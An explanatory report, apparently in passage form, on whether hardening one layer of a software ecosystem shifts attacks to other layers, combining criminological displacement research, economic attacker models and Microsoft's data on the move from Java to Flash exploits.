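# How hardening one layer of a software ecosystem shifts attacks to adjacent layers

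## Software layers and what counts as a shift in attacks

In computer security, displacement is the movement of attacks from a part of a software system that has become harder to attack to another part that has not. The idea comes from criminology, where researchers ask whether a crackdown on one street prevents burglaries or only moves them to nearby streets. Software makers face the same question whenever they pay for a defence. They gain little if every attack it stops turns up elsewhere, but the defence is worth the money if most of the attackers give up, even if a few attacks move to another part of the system. Telling these outcomes apart requires clear definitions and, even more, careful counting.

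### The layers of a website

A layer is a part of a software ecosystem with its own code, maintainers and defences. A small shop's website has at least four. Server software stores the pages and orders and sends pages to visitors. Add-ons, often written by outside companies or volunteers, give the server software extra functions such as a contact form or a payment page. The visitor's browser runs the code in each page on a computer that the shop does not control. The fourth layer consists of the developers' tools for writing, testing, assembling and publishing the site, along with libraries of ready-made code that they download from strangers.

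A thief who wants the customers' card numbers could get them at any of these layers: from the server's database, through a badly written add-on, on the customer's own machine, or by slipping malicious code into a library before the developers build the site. Some routes are harder than others, but all lead to the card numbers, so securing one might send the thief to another. Updating the shop's server every week does not protect the libraries. Attacks on libraries were widely reported in early 2026. *The Q1 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from Cisco's security research group Talos, listed incidents involving axios, a library that web programs use to fetch data, and Trivy, a scanner that looks for known flaws in other software.

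The same division works for newer systems, including the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which AI applications call outside tools. But where one layer ends is partly a matter of choice. Someone who splits the browser into five layers will find more displacement than someone who treats it as one, because shifts between parts of the browser then count as shifts between layers.

### Exploits, CVEs and hardening

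A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or input that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner did not intend. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of known flaws. It has one record for each publicly disclosed flaw, and each record is also called "a CVE" (OpenSSF, *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*). A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix is public, as defined in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review of zero-day attacks (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

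Hardening is any change that increases the effort or money needed to attack a layer. Examples include safer default settings, stronger logins, the removal of a risky feature, and sandboxing, which means running code in a closed compartment with little access to anything else. Hardening seldom makes attacks impossible, and an attacker with enough money can keep attacking the same layer. On phones, Charrier and colleagues found that some attackers had responded to new protections by chaining together more flaws in a single attack.

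### Displacement, diffusion and net effect

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, lists five things offenders can change in response to a defence: the time, place, target, method and type of crime. A move between software layers is mostly a change of target, usually with a change of method as well, since code that works against a server rarely works against a browser. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Electronic crime displacement*, which summarises a 2002 paper, applies the scheme to computers. After a company hardens its systems, offenders might pick a smaller business with weaker security, or bribe or threaten staff to get access.

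Criminologists disagree about whether it counts as displacement when new offenders take the place of those who have gone. The Australian institute says it does. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* calls it replacement, and keeps "displacement" for changes that offenders make in order to carry on. This stricter rule is hard to apply to software, because investigators often cannot identify an attacker, though they can often tell what the attack was for. A workable definition for software is therefore slightly wider. Displacement occurs when a defence prevents attacks at one layer and the same attackers, or others with the same aim, carry them out at another. It still excludes a newcomer who takes an arrested attacker's place at the same layer.

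Diffusion of benefits is the opposite effect, in which a defence at one layer also reduces attacks on layers it does not cover. Guerette's example is a project against shop burglary that also cuts shoplifting. In software, a gang that loses its main income might disband and so stop its sideline at another layer.

The net effect is the change in total attacks, or total harm, across all layers after the defence is introduced. Guerette illustrates it with invented figures. Crimes in the protected area fall from 200 to 100. In one neighbouring area they rise from 100 to 150 through displacement, and in another they fall from 75 to 50 through diffusion. The net effect is 75 fewer crimes.

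The harm done by displaced attacks matters as well as their number. Displacement can be "benign", when the crimes that reappear do less damage than those the defence stopped, or "malign", when they do more. A shop could be better off with twenty nuisance attacks on its contact form than with two thefts of its customer database. If a defence stopped the nuisance attacks but led to the thefts, the shop would be much worse off even though it recorded fewer attacks.

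### Shares and counts

Suppose layer A receives 60 attacks a month and layer B receives 40. After a defence is introduced, A receives 10 a month, so the defence has blocked 50. The table shows four possible outcomes for B.

| | Attacks on A | Attacks on B | Total | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| B stays level | 10 | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| B rises a little | 10 | 50 | 60 | 83% |
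| B absorbs everything | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| B falls too | 10 | 30 | 40 | 75% |

If B stays at 40, its share doubles to 80 percent even though no attacks have moved. If B rises to 50, its share is 83 percent, 10 of the 50 blocked attacks have moved, and the total has fallen by 40 percent. A reader who saw only the shares could hardly tell these cases apart. Shares mislead even more in the bottom row, where attacks on B have dropped by a quarter through diffusion but B's share has still nearly doubled.

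Google first counted 98 zero-days in 2023 and 75 in 2024, and the share affecting business products rose from 37 to 44 percent, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025). That is about 36 flaws in the first year and 33 in the second. Google has since revised its 2024 figures to 36 out of 78, which makes the number roughly level. Either way, the reported growth in attackers' focus on business products that year came from a fall in zero-days affecting other products.

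### Flaws found, attacks attempted, harm done

Writers on security regularly mix up counts of discovered flaws, attempted attacks and harm. Attackers may never try to exploit a discovered flaw, and an attempted attack may fail. Defences ultimately exist to prevent harm, such as stolen money or a hospital that has to stop operating, but harm is the hardest of the three to measure.

In 2026, the number of published vulnerabilities grew much faster than the number known to be exploited. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a running tally by the research group Epoch AI, shows 4,235 new CVEs in October 2025 and 17,001 in October 2026. The main reason for the rise is that people have been using AI models to find flaws in old code. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft published 975 advisories in September 2026, up from about 100 a month before June, and that attackers had exploited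 only 3 of the 975. According to *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), the number of CVEs grew by 105 percent over the year to September, while the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities grew by 37 percent. This suggests that attacks increased, but by much less than the number of CVEs would indicate.

Lists of exploited flaws record which flaws attackers have used but not how often, so a flaw that one spy used once counts the same as a flaw that criminals tried every day for six years. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) used sensor data from mid-2016 to the end of 2022 and found attempts against 12,243 flaws, or 6.4 percent of the 192,035 then in the catalogue. They had 6.4 million observations of those flaws, each one a day on which some sensor saw an attempt against a particular flaw.

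The share of flaws counted as exploited also depends on who keeps the list. Google's threat researchers put it at 0.23 percent of 2026's new flaws, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The security company VulnCheck puts it at around 1.4 percent, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The two presumably accept different evidence. According to Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision*, the US government's list has conservative criteria for inclusion and reflects what American agencies can see. One year can still be compared with the next if both figures come from the same list.

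The three measures can give very different results for the same product. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a box that controls refrigeration in supermarkets, and Clubic reports that attackers exploit two of them. The first attempt came an hour and forty minutes after the flaws appeared in the American national database. It hit a honeypot, a decoy machine that VulnCheck had set up to attract attackers, so it disrupted no real refrigeration. Meanwhile, saboteurs had interfered with the fridges of some 700 French supermarkets, and French investigators found XWEB controllers among the equipment the saboteurs had broken into. VulnCheck says the attackers at its decoys were opportunists with no connection to that campaign. A researcher who had only the decoy data would have seen many attacks but none of the harm to supermarkets.

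### Four tests for a claim of displacement

A claim that hardening one layer shifted attacks to another should pass four tests:

1. Timing: the rise at the new layer follows the defence.
2. Same attackers or aim: the people behind the new attacks, or at least their purpose, match those behind the old ones.
3. Absolute numbers: attacks on the new layer increase in number and not only as a share.
4. No better rival: no other cause explains the change more convincingly.

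All of these require attacks on the hardened layer to have fallen first, because otherwise there are no displaced attacks to look for in other layers.

Judging the timing of a shift requires figures from before the defence, which people often neglect to collect. If attacks on B were already rising, the defence at A can explain at most an acceleration. Displacement can also emerge gradually, so Guerette advises measuring for as long as possible afterwards. When a software maker announces a change months ahead, attackers can begin to move before it takes effect. Short series are also unreliable. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's researchers cautioning that monthly counts of exploited flaws swing with makers' publication schedules and with single bursts of attacks.

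The test of attackers and aim is probably the hardest to pass on public evidence. Police can check whether people they used to arrest in one district now turn up in another. Security researchers look for the same malicious code, rented servers or kind of victim, and sometimes they find a link. Charrier and colleagues, for example, tied one extortion group or its associates to zero-days in four of the five years to 2025. When the attackers can't be identified, a shared aim is enough, but it has to be specific. Card thieves who move from the server to the browser pass the test, but spies who break into an office network in the same month aren't part of that shift, even if the dates match closely.

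When displacement is measured in absolute numbers, the layer where analysts look for it must be chosen carefully. Guerette says there should be a logical reason to expect offenders there, and the area should be about the right size. Ten extra attacks are obvious at a layer that used to receive 40, but hard to distinguish from ordinary variation at one that receives 4,000. An honest analyst looking at the larger layer could report no displacement even though a fifth of the blocked attacks had moved there.

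Some rival causes act on every layer at once, and a comparison group can catch those. Guerette reprints formulas by British crime scientists that adjust for such background changes. In the example above, add a layer C that the defence could not have affected. Scale the old counts for A and B by the change at C to get the counts one would have expected without the defence, then subtract the actual ones:

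Total net effect = (expected A − actual A) + (expected B − actual B)

If C stays at 100 attacks, this gives (60 − 10) + (40 − 50), or 40 attacks prevented. If C instead rises from 100 to 125 because attacks of every kind are up by a quarter, the expected counts become 75 for A and 50 for B. The sum is then (75 − 10) + (50 − 50), or 65 prevented, and the apparent displacement to B disappears because B grew no faster than C. A suitable C is hard to find, though. A competitor's product is similar enough to the hardened one for a fair comparison, but attackers may have moved to it because of that similarity.

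A comparison layer cannot account for a cause that affects only A or only B, so an analyst has to look for such causes one at a time. For example, if A gets a new defence in the same month that police break up a gang attacking it, the analyst may credit the defence with stopping attacks that the police stopped, and a later rise at B can look like attacks displaced from A. When customers leave one product for another, attackers also have reason to follow them, regardless of any hardening. Jacobs and colleagues suspected that attacks track a vendor's market share, and their prediction model accounts for the vendor of the flawed product.

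A change in detection can make attacks appear to shift when they haven't, or hide a real shift. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the zero-days that Google counted in 2025, a marked drop from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser hardening works, but they add that attackers have become better at hiding, which would also lower the count. They also think their figure for devices at the edge of company networks is too low, because most of these devices cannot run the usual monitoring software. Changes in how flaws are recorded can similarly distort counts of flaws. The Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and then, as Epoch AI notes, issued them for thousands of bug fixes. Reports of flaws jumped in 2024 and 2025, which could have happened without any increase in the number of attackers.

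The last common rival explanation for an apparent shift in attacks is that researchers have started looking in a new place. CVEs from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rose by 141 percent in the first four months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes part of the rise to an audit in which AI models searched Firefox's code. One round of the audit found 271 old bugs. Anyone who read the CVE count as a count of attacks would have wrongly concluded that attackers were returning to the browser, when defenders were finding and removing its bugs. New kinds of software also attract researchers' attention. Google's researchers tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them from 2026, and Help Net Security reports that they could confirm attacks on only a handful.

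## What crime research and models of attackers predict

In 1970, Britain began requiring all new cars to have steering-column locks, which stop a thief from turning the wheel without the key. New cars' share of car thefts fell from 20.9 percent in 1969 to 5.1 percent in 1973, but total thefts stayed roughly constant because thieves switched to older cars without locks. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*, this is one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gains from a defence.

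The two percentages are shares, but they can be treated as counts because the total barely changed. Out of every 100 car thefts, about 16 moved from new cars to old ones, and thefts of old cars rose by a fifth. Displacement was therefore almost complete, unless car theft was growing anyway. If it was, thieves would have taken more old cars even without the locks, and the locks prevented more thefts than the flat total suggests. Over a longer period, the locks seem to have reduced theft for temporary use, presumably because unprotected cars gradually went out of use.

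A German helmet law had a very different result. From 1980, police could easily spot a motorcyclist without a helmet, so a thief had to bring one. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose from 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts rose at first but ended below their 1980 level. Even if the law caused the whole increase in car thefts, only 6 percent of the prevented motorcycle thefts moved to cars. An old car is a good substitute for a new one, but the Center argues that the young men who steal most motorcycles have no close substitute for them. Bicycles are less fun, and a thief has to break into a car before he can start it.

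### How often reviewers found displacement

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of "situational" crime prevention, which changes the setting of a crime, for instance with locks or better lighting, without trying to reform the offender. They began with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 contained a total of 574 checks for displacement or diffusion. The breakdown below, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, covers 572 of these checks.

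| What might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

For software, the upper rows of the table matter more than the bottom row, which criminologists often quote as evidence that displacement is the exception and that diffusion is just as likely. Nearly two thirds of the diffusion that reviewers found was spatial, meaning that crime also fell in the streets around the protected area. Without the checks on place, displacement appears in 28 percent of cases and diffusion in 17 percent. Software layers have no surrounding streets, and a move between them is mostly a change of target, for which the figures are 33 percent for displacement and 24 percent for diffusion. Those two figures come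 from just 80 checks, so the difference could easily be chance.

How often displacement occurs also doesn't measure how much crime moves. Guerette and Bowers were able to compare the changes in crime in protected and nearby areas in 13 studies. They found that when crime moved to nearby areas, it rose there by less, on average, than it fell in the protected area. The Center cites an earlier review by the criminologist John Eck, in which only three of 33 studies reported substantial displacement.

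A newer review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives higher percentages for both effects. It covered studies published up to March 2021. Of the 69 that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55 percent) found some, and of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 (91 percent) found it. These figures aren't comparable with the 2009 ones, because CREST counted whole studies, and a study counted as finding displacement if just one of its several checks showed it. The diffusion figure may also be too high, because researchers who saw no diffusion probably didn't always report it. Only one of the studies found a change of target. After householders marked their property, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose.

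Both reviews rest on weak evidence. Many of the evaluations behind the 2009 figures were too poorly designed to support a confident answer, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, and the reviewers recorded only whether the data were "consistent with" displacement. Evaluations can also miss displacement when offenders move to something nobody is counting, and the Center gives a switch to internet fraud as an example.

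### The weighted displacement quotient

To express how much crime has moved, criminologists use the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which Bowers and Johnson (2003) introduced in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*. It compares the change in a buffer zone, where displaced crime is likely to appear, with the change in the protected area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the formula as:

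WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R is the number of crimes in the protected area, D the number in the buffer zone, and C the number in a comparison area, which again corrects for background changes. The small letters b and a mean before and after.

The formula works equally well for software layers. Suppose again that a defence cuts attacks on layer A from 60 to 10 a month, that layer B received 40 before it, and that comparison layer C stays at 100. The bottom half of the formula is then 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, and the quotient depends on what happens at B:

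| Attacks on B afterwards | WDQ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.2 | Diffusion adds a fifth to the gain at A |
| 40 | 0 | Neither effect |
| 50 | −0.2 | A fifth of the gain at A has moved to B |
| 90 | −1 | Displacement cancels the gain |
| 100 | −1.2 | The defence has made matters worse |

A quotient above +1 would mean that attacks fell by more at B than at A. These readings hold only if attacks on A fell relative to C. If they rose, the denominator is positive, and an increase at B produces a positive quotient that looks like diffusion.

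The quotient also doesn't show how much of a change is due to chance. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explains that confidence intervals can't be calculated for it, and offers a related statistic, the weighted displacement difference, for which they can. The problem is serious when counts are small. If attacks arrive independently and at random, the difference between monthly counts of 40 and 50 has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so B's count could easily rise from 40 to 50 without any attacker having moved.

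### Why electronic crime may differ

Burglars prefer places they know, so the likelihood of displacement falls with distance from the original crime. Criminologists call this pattern familiarity decay, and it is one reason why so much crime stops instead of moving elsewhere. Distance hardly matters to someone attacking a server over the internet. Smith, Wolanin and Worthington argued in a 2003 paper for the Australian Institute of Criminology, *e-Crime Solutions and Crime Displacement*, that the online world favours displacement because many offenders work remotely and anonymously, with technology they can easily adapt to get around new controls.

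Skills are still an obstacle, since offenders also prefer targets and methods they know. But the obstacle is smaller for software attackers than for burglars, because an attacker can download an exploit, while a burglar has to learn to pick a new lock. Smith and colleagues pointed to chat rooms where hackers quickly shared new strategies and targets. Exploit writers also rent their work to people who could not have written it. If one person finds a way into the next layer, hundreds of others may be able to use it.

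Diffusion may be weaker online. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd attribute it to offenders being unsure how far the extra risk extends and exaggerating how much less rewarding the crime has become. A burglar who hears about new alarms may avoid the whole neighbourhood because finding out which houses have them is risky. An attacker can run a program that tries thousands of websites overnight at little risk, and so has less reason to avoid the undefended ones.

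All this was reasoning by analogy. Smith and colleagues wrote that empirical evidence of displacement in electronic crime was "not yet available", and most of their paper lists ways it might happen. The most relevant study they cited found evidence against displacement. Canadian researchers had asked whether people who altered stolen credit cards switched to counterfeiting when the equipment became available, and found that quite different groups committed the two crimes. From the totals alone, the change could easily have looked like displacement. Smith and colleagues concluded that offenders need the right skills and contacts as well as a new opportunity.

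### The iterated weakest link

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010), a security economics paper shortened from a 2009 version, models a contest over several rounds between one defender and one rational attacker. The defender owns an asset that the attacker can reach by several routes. In each round, the defender decides which routes to close, knowing the price of closing each one but only estimating what each would cost the attacker to use. The attacker knows the true costs and takes the cheapest open route, but only if the asset is worth more than the attack would cost.

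In this example with invented numbers, the prize is $100 per round and there are four routes to it. One attacker is skilled, and the other is a novice who has to spend twice as much on every route.

| Route | Skilled attacker's cost | Skilled attacker's profit | Novice's cost | Novice's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $20 | $80 | $40 | $60 |
| Add-on | $35 | $65 | $70 | $30 |
| Browser | $60 | $40 | $120 | −$20 |
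| Build tool | $130 | −$30 | $260 | −$160 |

Both attackers start with the server. When the defender closes it, both move to the add-on, so displacement is complete and the defence only reduces the attackers' profit. When the defender closes the add-on, the skilled attacker moves to the browser and the novice gives up, so half of the blocked attacks move. When the defender closes the browser, the skilled attacker gives up as well. Neither attacker targets the build tool, even though it is undefended.

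The same kind of defence can displace all, half or none of the attacks it blocks, depending on what else is open. Someone who measured displacement only after the server closed might reasonably conclude that hardening is useless, although closing two more routes ends the attacks altogether. The size of the payoff matters just as much. At $200 per round, closing the first three routes would no longer stop the skilled attacker, who could use the build tool at a profit of $70.

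The order of events also depends on the defender. Someone who closed the server, the add-on and the browser on the same day would see no displacement. Böhme and Moore show why defenders often don't do this. Their main calculation has 25 routes, with expected attack costs rising from $15,000 in steps of $1,000, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knows the attacker's costs exactly does best to close 11 routes at the start, and no attacks follow. With moderate uncertainty, it's better to close 9 and then close more as needed after seeing where the attacker goes. Attacks then occur in about 6 percent of rounds, but the return on security spending is 53 percent, compared with 31 percent for a defender who has to choose all the routes to close in advance. At the highest level of uncertainty they tested, the best plan is to close just 3 routes at first and accept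 attacks in a third of rounds.

Some displacement is therefore expected when defenders spend their money sensibly. It may still be bad for everyone else, because the model counts only the defender's own losses, not harm to customers or other companies. Defenders can also make the later routes more expensive before any attack happens. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to secure software engineering, which raises the attacker's costs and reduces the defender's uncertainty about where the flaws are.

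The evidence for the model is limited. Böhme and Moore illustrate it with card fraud and with networks of hijacked computers, whose operators gather at the most careless internet providers and leave only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. But they don't fit the model to data on attacks. The model also assumes that the attacker knows the true cost of every route and can change routes immediately, which seems to describe a well-funded professional better than the average criminal.

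### The work-averse attacker

In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) assume that switching to a new attack route takes a lot of work. They focus on mass attackers, who target large numbers of ordinary machines and don't much care which ones they get. They wanted to explain why these attackers use only a small fraction of the known flaws, when the usual advice to fix every severe flaw assumes that someone will eventually exploit each one.

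In their model, an attacker pays a large fixed cost to develop an exploit. It works against a share θ of N machines. Owners install patches at a rate λ, so the number of machines still vulnerable after time t is:

N × θ × e^(−λt)

If an exploit works on 100,000 machines and half of those still vulnerable are patched every six months, it still works on 25,000 after a year. Keeping it in use costs very little, because attackers can automate the disguises that hide it from antivirus software. The attacker therefore keeps using the old exploit until its income falls far enough to make a new one worth the investment. A second exploit for the same version of the same program is almost never worth it, because it works on the same machines. An exploit for other software could reach many new machines, which makes switching earlier more attractive. With discount rates common in economics, the model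 gives a minimum wait of roughly 100 to 400 days.

The researchers tested this on records from the antivirus company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years each. The data contained 2.3 million observations of successive pairs of attacks on similar machines. In every category of software, the second attack usually used the same flaw as the first. A machine became as likely to face an attack on a new flaw as on the old one only after about 800 days. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent still used the same exploit. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), put the life of an exploit at two years and found that the rate at which new exploits arrived depended on how often the software was updated rather than on elapsed time.

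Attacks on two different flaws in the same version were rare, as the model predicts. An apparent exception in Internet Explorer came from a single pair of flaws, where the exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other. The second exploit therefore took almost no effort to write, and attackers had no reason to wait. The result may hold less well today, because Symantec's data date from 2013 or earlier. If AI models now make exploits much easier to write, attackers should replace them sooner.

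The study's data also do not identify individual attackers, and its full statistical model explains only 13 percent of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce the same pattern as attackers' reluctance to work, though they think the busy underground market makes this unlikely. The main limitation for understanding displacement is that they did not follow attackers before and after a particular defence, so their results show how slowly mass attackers change tools but not where they direct their attacks afterwards.

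Suppose the skilled attacker in the earlier example has to pay a fixed cost of $500 for a new exploit before using a new route, and expects each route to stay open for ten rounds. The add-on would bring in $650 over that time, which is more than the exploit costs. The browser would bring in only $400, so the attacker would now give up after one fewer closure. Renting a ready-made browser exploit for $100 would make the move to the browser profitable again.

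### Predictions for software

This research suggests five conditions that should affect how many attacks move to another layer, and how soon:

1. **Similarity.** Displacement should be large when another layer leads to the same prize and attackers can reuse their skills or code there, as car thieves could with older cars. It should be small when the alternative requires a different trade.
2. **The prize.** Attackers with a lot to gain should keep moving through several closures, while opportunists should drop out early.
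3. **Coverage.** If a defence protects only people who install a new version, mass attackers should first concentrate on those who haven't. These users are the software equivalent of the owners of old cars, and attacks on other layers should grow only as their number shrinks.
4. **Tools for sale.** Attackers should move faster to a layer for which someone already sells or shares a working exploit.
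5. **Closing routes together.** Hardening several cheap routes at once should displace fewer attacks than hardening them one after another.

The two models differ most on timing. Böhme and Moore's attacker moves in the next round, so attacks on the neighbouring layer should rise almost immediately after a defence takes effect. Allodi and colleagues' attacker may take a year or two to move. A slow response would be much harder to attribute to the defence, because other causes would have more time to affect attacks.

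## Browser plug-ins: from Java to Flash to the browser itself

In the early 2000s, the worst outbreaks on Windows came through network services, the parts of the system that listen for messages from other computers. The Blaster worm of August 2003 and the Sasser worm of spring 2004 each spread through a flaw in such a service, and a computer could be infected just by being online. In August 2004, Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on a firewall by default. The firewall discarded incoming messages that the computer hadn't requested, so most worms could no longer reach the services behind it. It didn't block web pages and files that users fetched themselves, and over the next few years attackers increasingly targeted the programs that opened them, such as browsers and document readers.

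This looks like displacement, but the figures from the period can't establish it. Microsoft's half-yearly security reports counted infections. According to Computerworld's *ActiveX bugs pose threat Vista Microsoft reports*, Microsoft's free removal tool found malware on about three machines per thousand runs on updated Windows Vista, and machines with XP Service Pack 2 were more than three times as likely to be infected. These counts don't show which layer the malware came through.

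The motives don't match well either. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 19* (Anthe, Chrzan and colleagues, 2015) describes the old worms as attempts to disrupt networks, whereas most browser attackers a few years later wanted money. The timing is also doubtful, because criminals were already infecting people's computers through Internet Explorer in June 2004, two months before the service pack came out.

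Attacks on network services also continued. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, spread through a flaw in the Windows service for sharing files and printers. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report volume 10* (Lam, 2011), a summary of Microsoft's data, shows that in 2010 it was still the most active malware family on company computers, though only ninth on the wider internet. The firewall may explain part of the gap. Companies open it to this service inside their networks so that their machines can share files, and one infected laptop can then carry the worm in. Later versions of Conficker also spread by guessing passwords and through USB sticks, so its rank doesn't reflect only attacks on the service. The same data also show attacks on client programs growing, with those on Java rising sharply from the second quarter of 2010.

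### How plug-ins and exploit kits worked

A browser plug-in was a separate program, usually from another company, that ran inside the browser and handled content the browser couldn't display itself. Java ran small programs called applets, Adobe's Flash Player played animations, games and video, and other plug-ins opened PDF documents. When a page contained a Flash file, the browser typically opened it in Flash Player without asking the user. A flaw in the plug-in could therefore expose anyone who visited a malicious page, however secure the browser's own code was.

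Plug-ins were attractive to attackers because some were on more computers than any single browser, the same exploit could often work in several browsers, and security researchers had paid them less attention. Batchelder, Blackbird and colleagues (2015) point out in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 18* that computer makers often installed add-ons before sale, so some owners didn't know they had software that needed updating. As a result, old exploits stayed useful for years. The most common Java exploit in late 2015 used a flaw that Oracle, Java's maker, had fixed in June 2012, as Anthe, Ben Zvi and colleagues (2016) report in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 20*. The model of the work-averse attacker predicts this continued use of old exploits.

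Defences elsewhere in Windows probably made Java more attractive to attackers. Windows had gained two protections against exploits that corrupt a program's memory: one stops the processor from running code stored in areas meant for data, and the other loads programs at unpredictable addresses. Several popular Java exploits got around Java's own permission checks without corrupting memory, so these protections didn't stop them. In its report on the second half of 2013, Microsoft found that memory corruption accounted for a clear majority of exploit-kit detections in 2010 but had since lost ground to other techniques, and it named the two protections as a likely factor. The number of attacks on Java also grew. According to Ghacks' *Microsoft Sees Huge Increase In Java Exploit Attempts, Surpassing Adobe*, Microsoft's count rose from under 500,000 to more than 6 million by the third quarter of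 2010.

An exploit kit was a set of ready-made exploits that criminals bought or rented. They put the kit's pages on a web server, often one they had broken into. When someone visited, the kit checked which browser and plug-ins the computer had, picked a matching exploit, and used it to install malware. Early kits took some expertise to run, but Blackhole, which came out in 2010, suited beginners. Its control screen showed customers where their victims came from and how many infections had succeeded. One extortion gang reportedly made $50,000 a day in 2012 from malware that kits installed.

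Microsoft found that by 2013 nearly three quarters of the exploits in kits targeted Java, and Java accounted for 84.6 to 98.5 percent of kit-related detections each month. Kits also made it easy to change targets. If a kit's developers replaced a Java exploit with one for Flash, all their customers would start attacking Flash without any extra work.

In 2012, an engineer on Chrome's security team pointed to data showing that exploit kits infected about 15 percent of visitors who used Internet Explorer or Firefox and about 0 percent of those who used Chrome. Most of the successful exploits used old flaws in Java, Flash and Adobe's PDF reader for which fixes already existed. The engineer mostly credited how Chrome handled other companies' software. It blocked outdated plug-ins and less common ones such as Java by default, updated Flash along with itself, and opened PDFs in its own sandboxed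 viewer.

A browser maker can therefore harden a layer it doesn't own. But the comparison uses success rates rather than attack counts, so it can't show whether Chrome's defences displaced any attacks. A kit could try every visitor with almost no extra effort, so its operator had little reason to change methods while 15 in 100 users of the other browsers were still falling victim. Chrome's users may also have been more careful than average about installing updates.

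### Java's decline in Microsoft's data

Two changes in 2014 extended protection to people who used other browsers. Starting in January, new versions of Java by default blocked browser applets that lacked a digital signature, which identifies the publisher. In September, Internet Explorer began blocking outdated versions of Java.

The best-known figures on what happened next come from a feature that Microsoft added to Internet Explorer 11 in late 2013. Before loading plug-in content, the browser passed the page's code to the computer's security software, which could block the page if it looked malicious. Microsoft counted each kind of plug-in content, or "object", on the malicious pages. The resulting percentages are shares rather than totals, and they cover only users of Internet Explorer 11 whose security software supported the feature. The table's last column comes from a separate measurement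 and shows the percentage of computers that encountered Angler, the most common exploit kit of the period.

| Quarter | Java's share of objects | Flash's share of objects | Computers that met Angler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2014 | 48.9% | Below Java's | 1.04% |
| Q3 2014 | 39.8% or 45.3% | Largest | 0.87% |
| Q4 2014 | 9.9% | Largest | 0.86% |
| Q1 2015 | Not stated | 93.3% | 0.86% |
| Q4 2015 | Negligible | 99.2% | 0.92% |
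| Q2 2016 | Not stated | 69.3% | 0.40% |

Flash objects were already the most common type of threat detected on malicious pages in every quarter of 2014 except the second, so the later change was in the size of their lead. Microsoft's *Keeping Adobe Flash Player* (2016) instead presents it as a move from Java to Flash, stating that Flash objects "have become the most commonly detected threat" on these pages as defences against Java attacks gained the upper hand.

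Microsoft's staff also disagreed about which defence had worked. In the body of the report, Batchelder and colleagues suggest that the drop in Java's share may be due to the signature rule, but the foreword credits Internet Explorer's block on outdated Java. The foreword's explanation is more convincing. Java's share was still 48.9 percent months after the signature rule took effect. The rule came with a new version of Java, so it did not protect people who never updated, and they were the ones vulnerable to the most common Java exploits, which all used flaws that updates had fixed. The browser's block did protect them, and Java's share fell sharply in the first full quarter after it was introduced.

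Microsoft published two figures for the third quarter, and they differ on how sudden the collapse was. About a quarter of the fall from 48.9 to 9.9 percent came before the last quarter of the year if the first figure, 39.8 percent, is right, but less than a tenth did if the right figure is the 45.3 percent that Anthe and colleagues gave six months later. They don't explain the difference, though they mention that Microsoft regularly refined its methods.

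But attacks on Java were already declining before either defence was introduced. Microsoft's security software detected Java attacks on fewer computers in each quarter of 2013, and the share of computers that encountered the most common Java exploit fell from 0.72% to 0.32% over the year. The 2014 defences therefore cannot explain why the decline began, though they can explain why it continued or sped up.

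### Whether attacks on Flash increased

Microsoft's reports also give absolute figures called encounter rates. An encounter rate is the percentage of computers that reported at least one attempted attack of a given kind in a quarter. The rates cover computers that ran Microsoft's security software and whose users had agreed to share data. An attempt counts even if the computer was never vulnerable to it, so the rates measure attempted attacks rather than harm.

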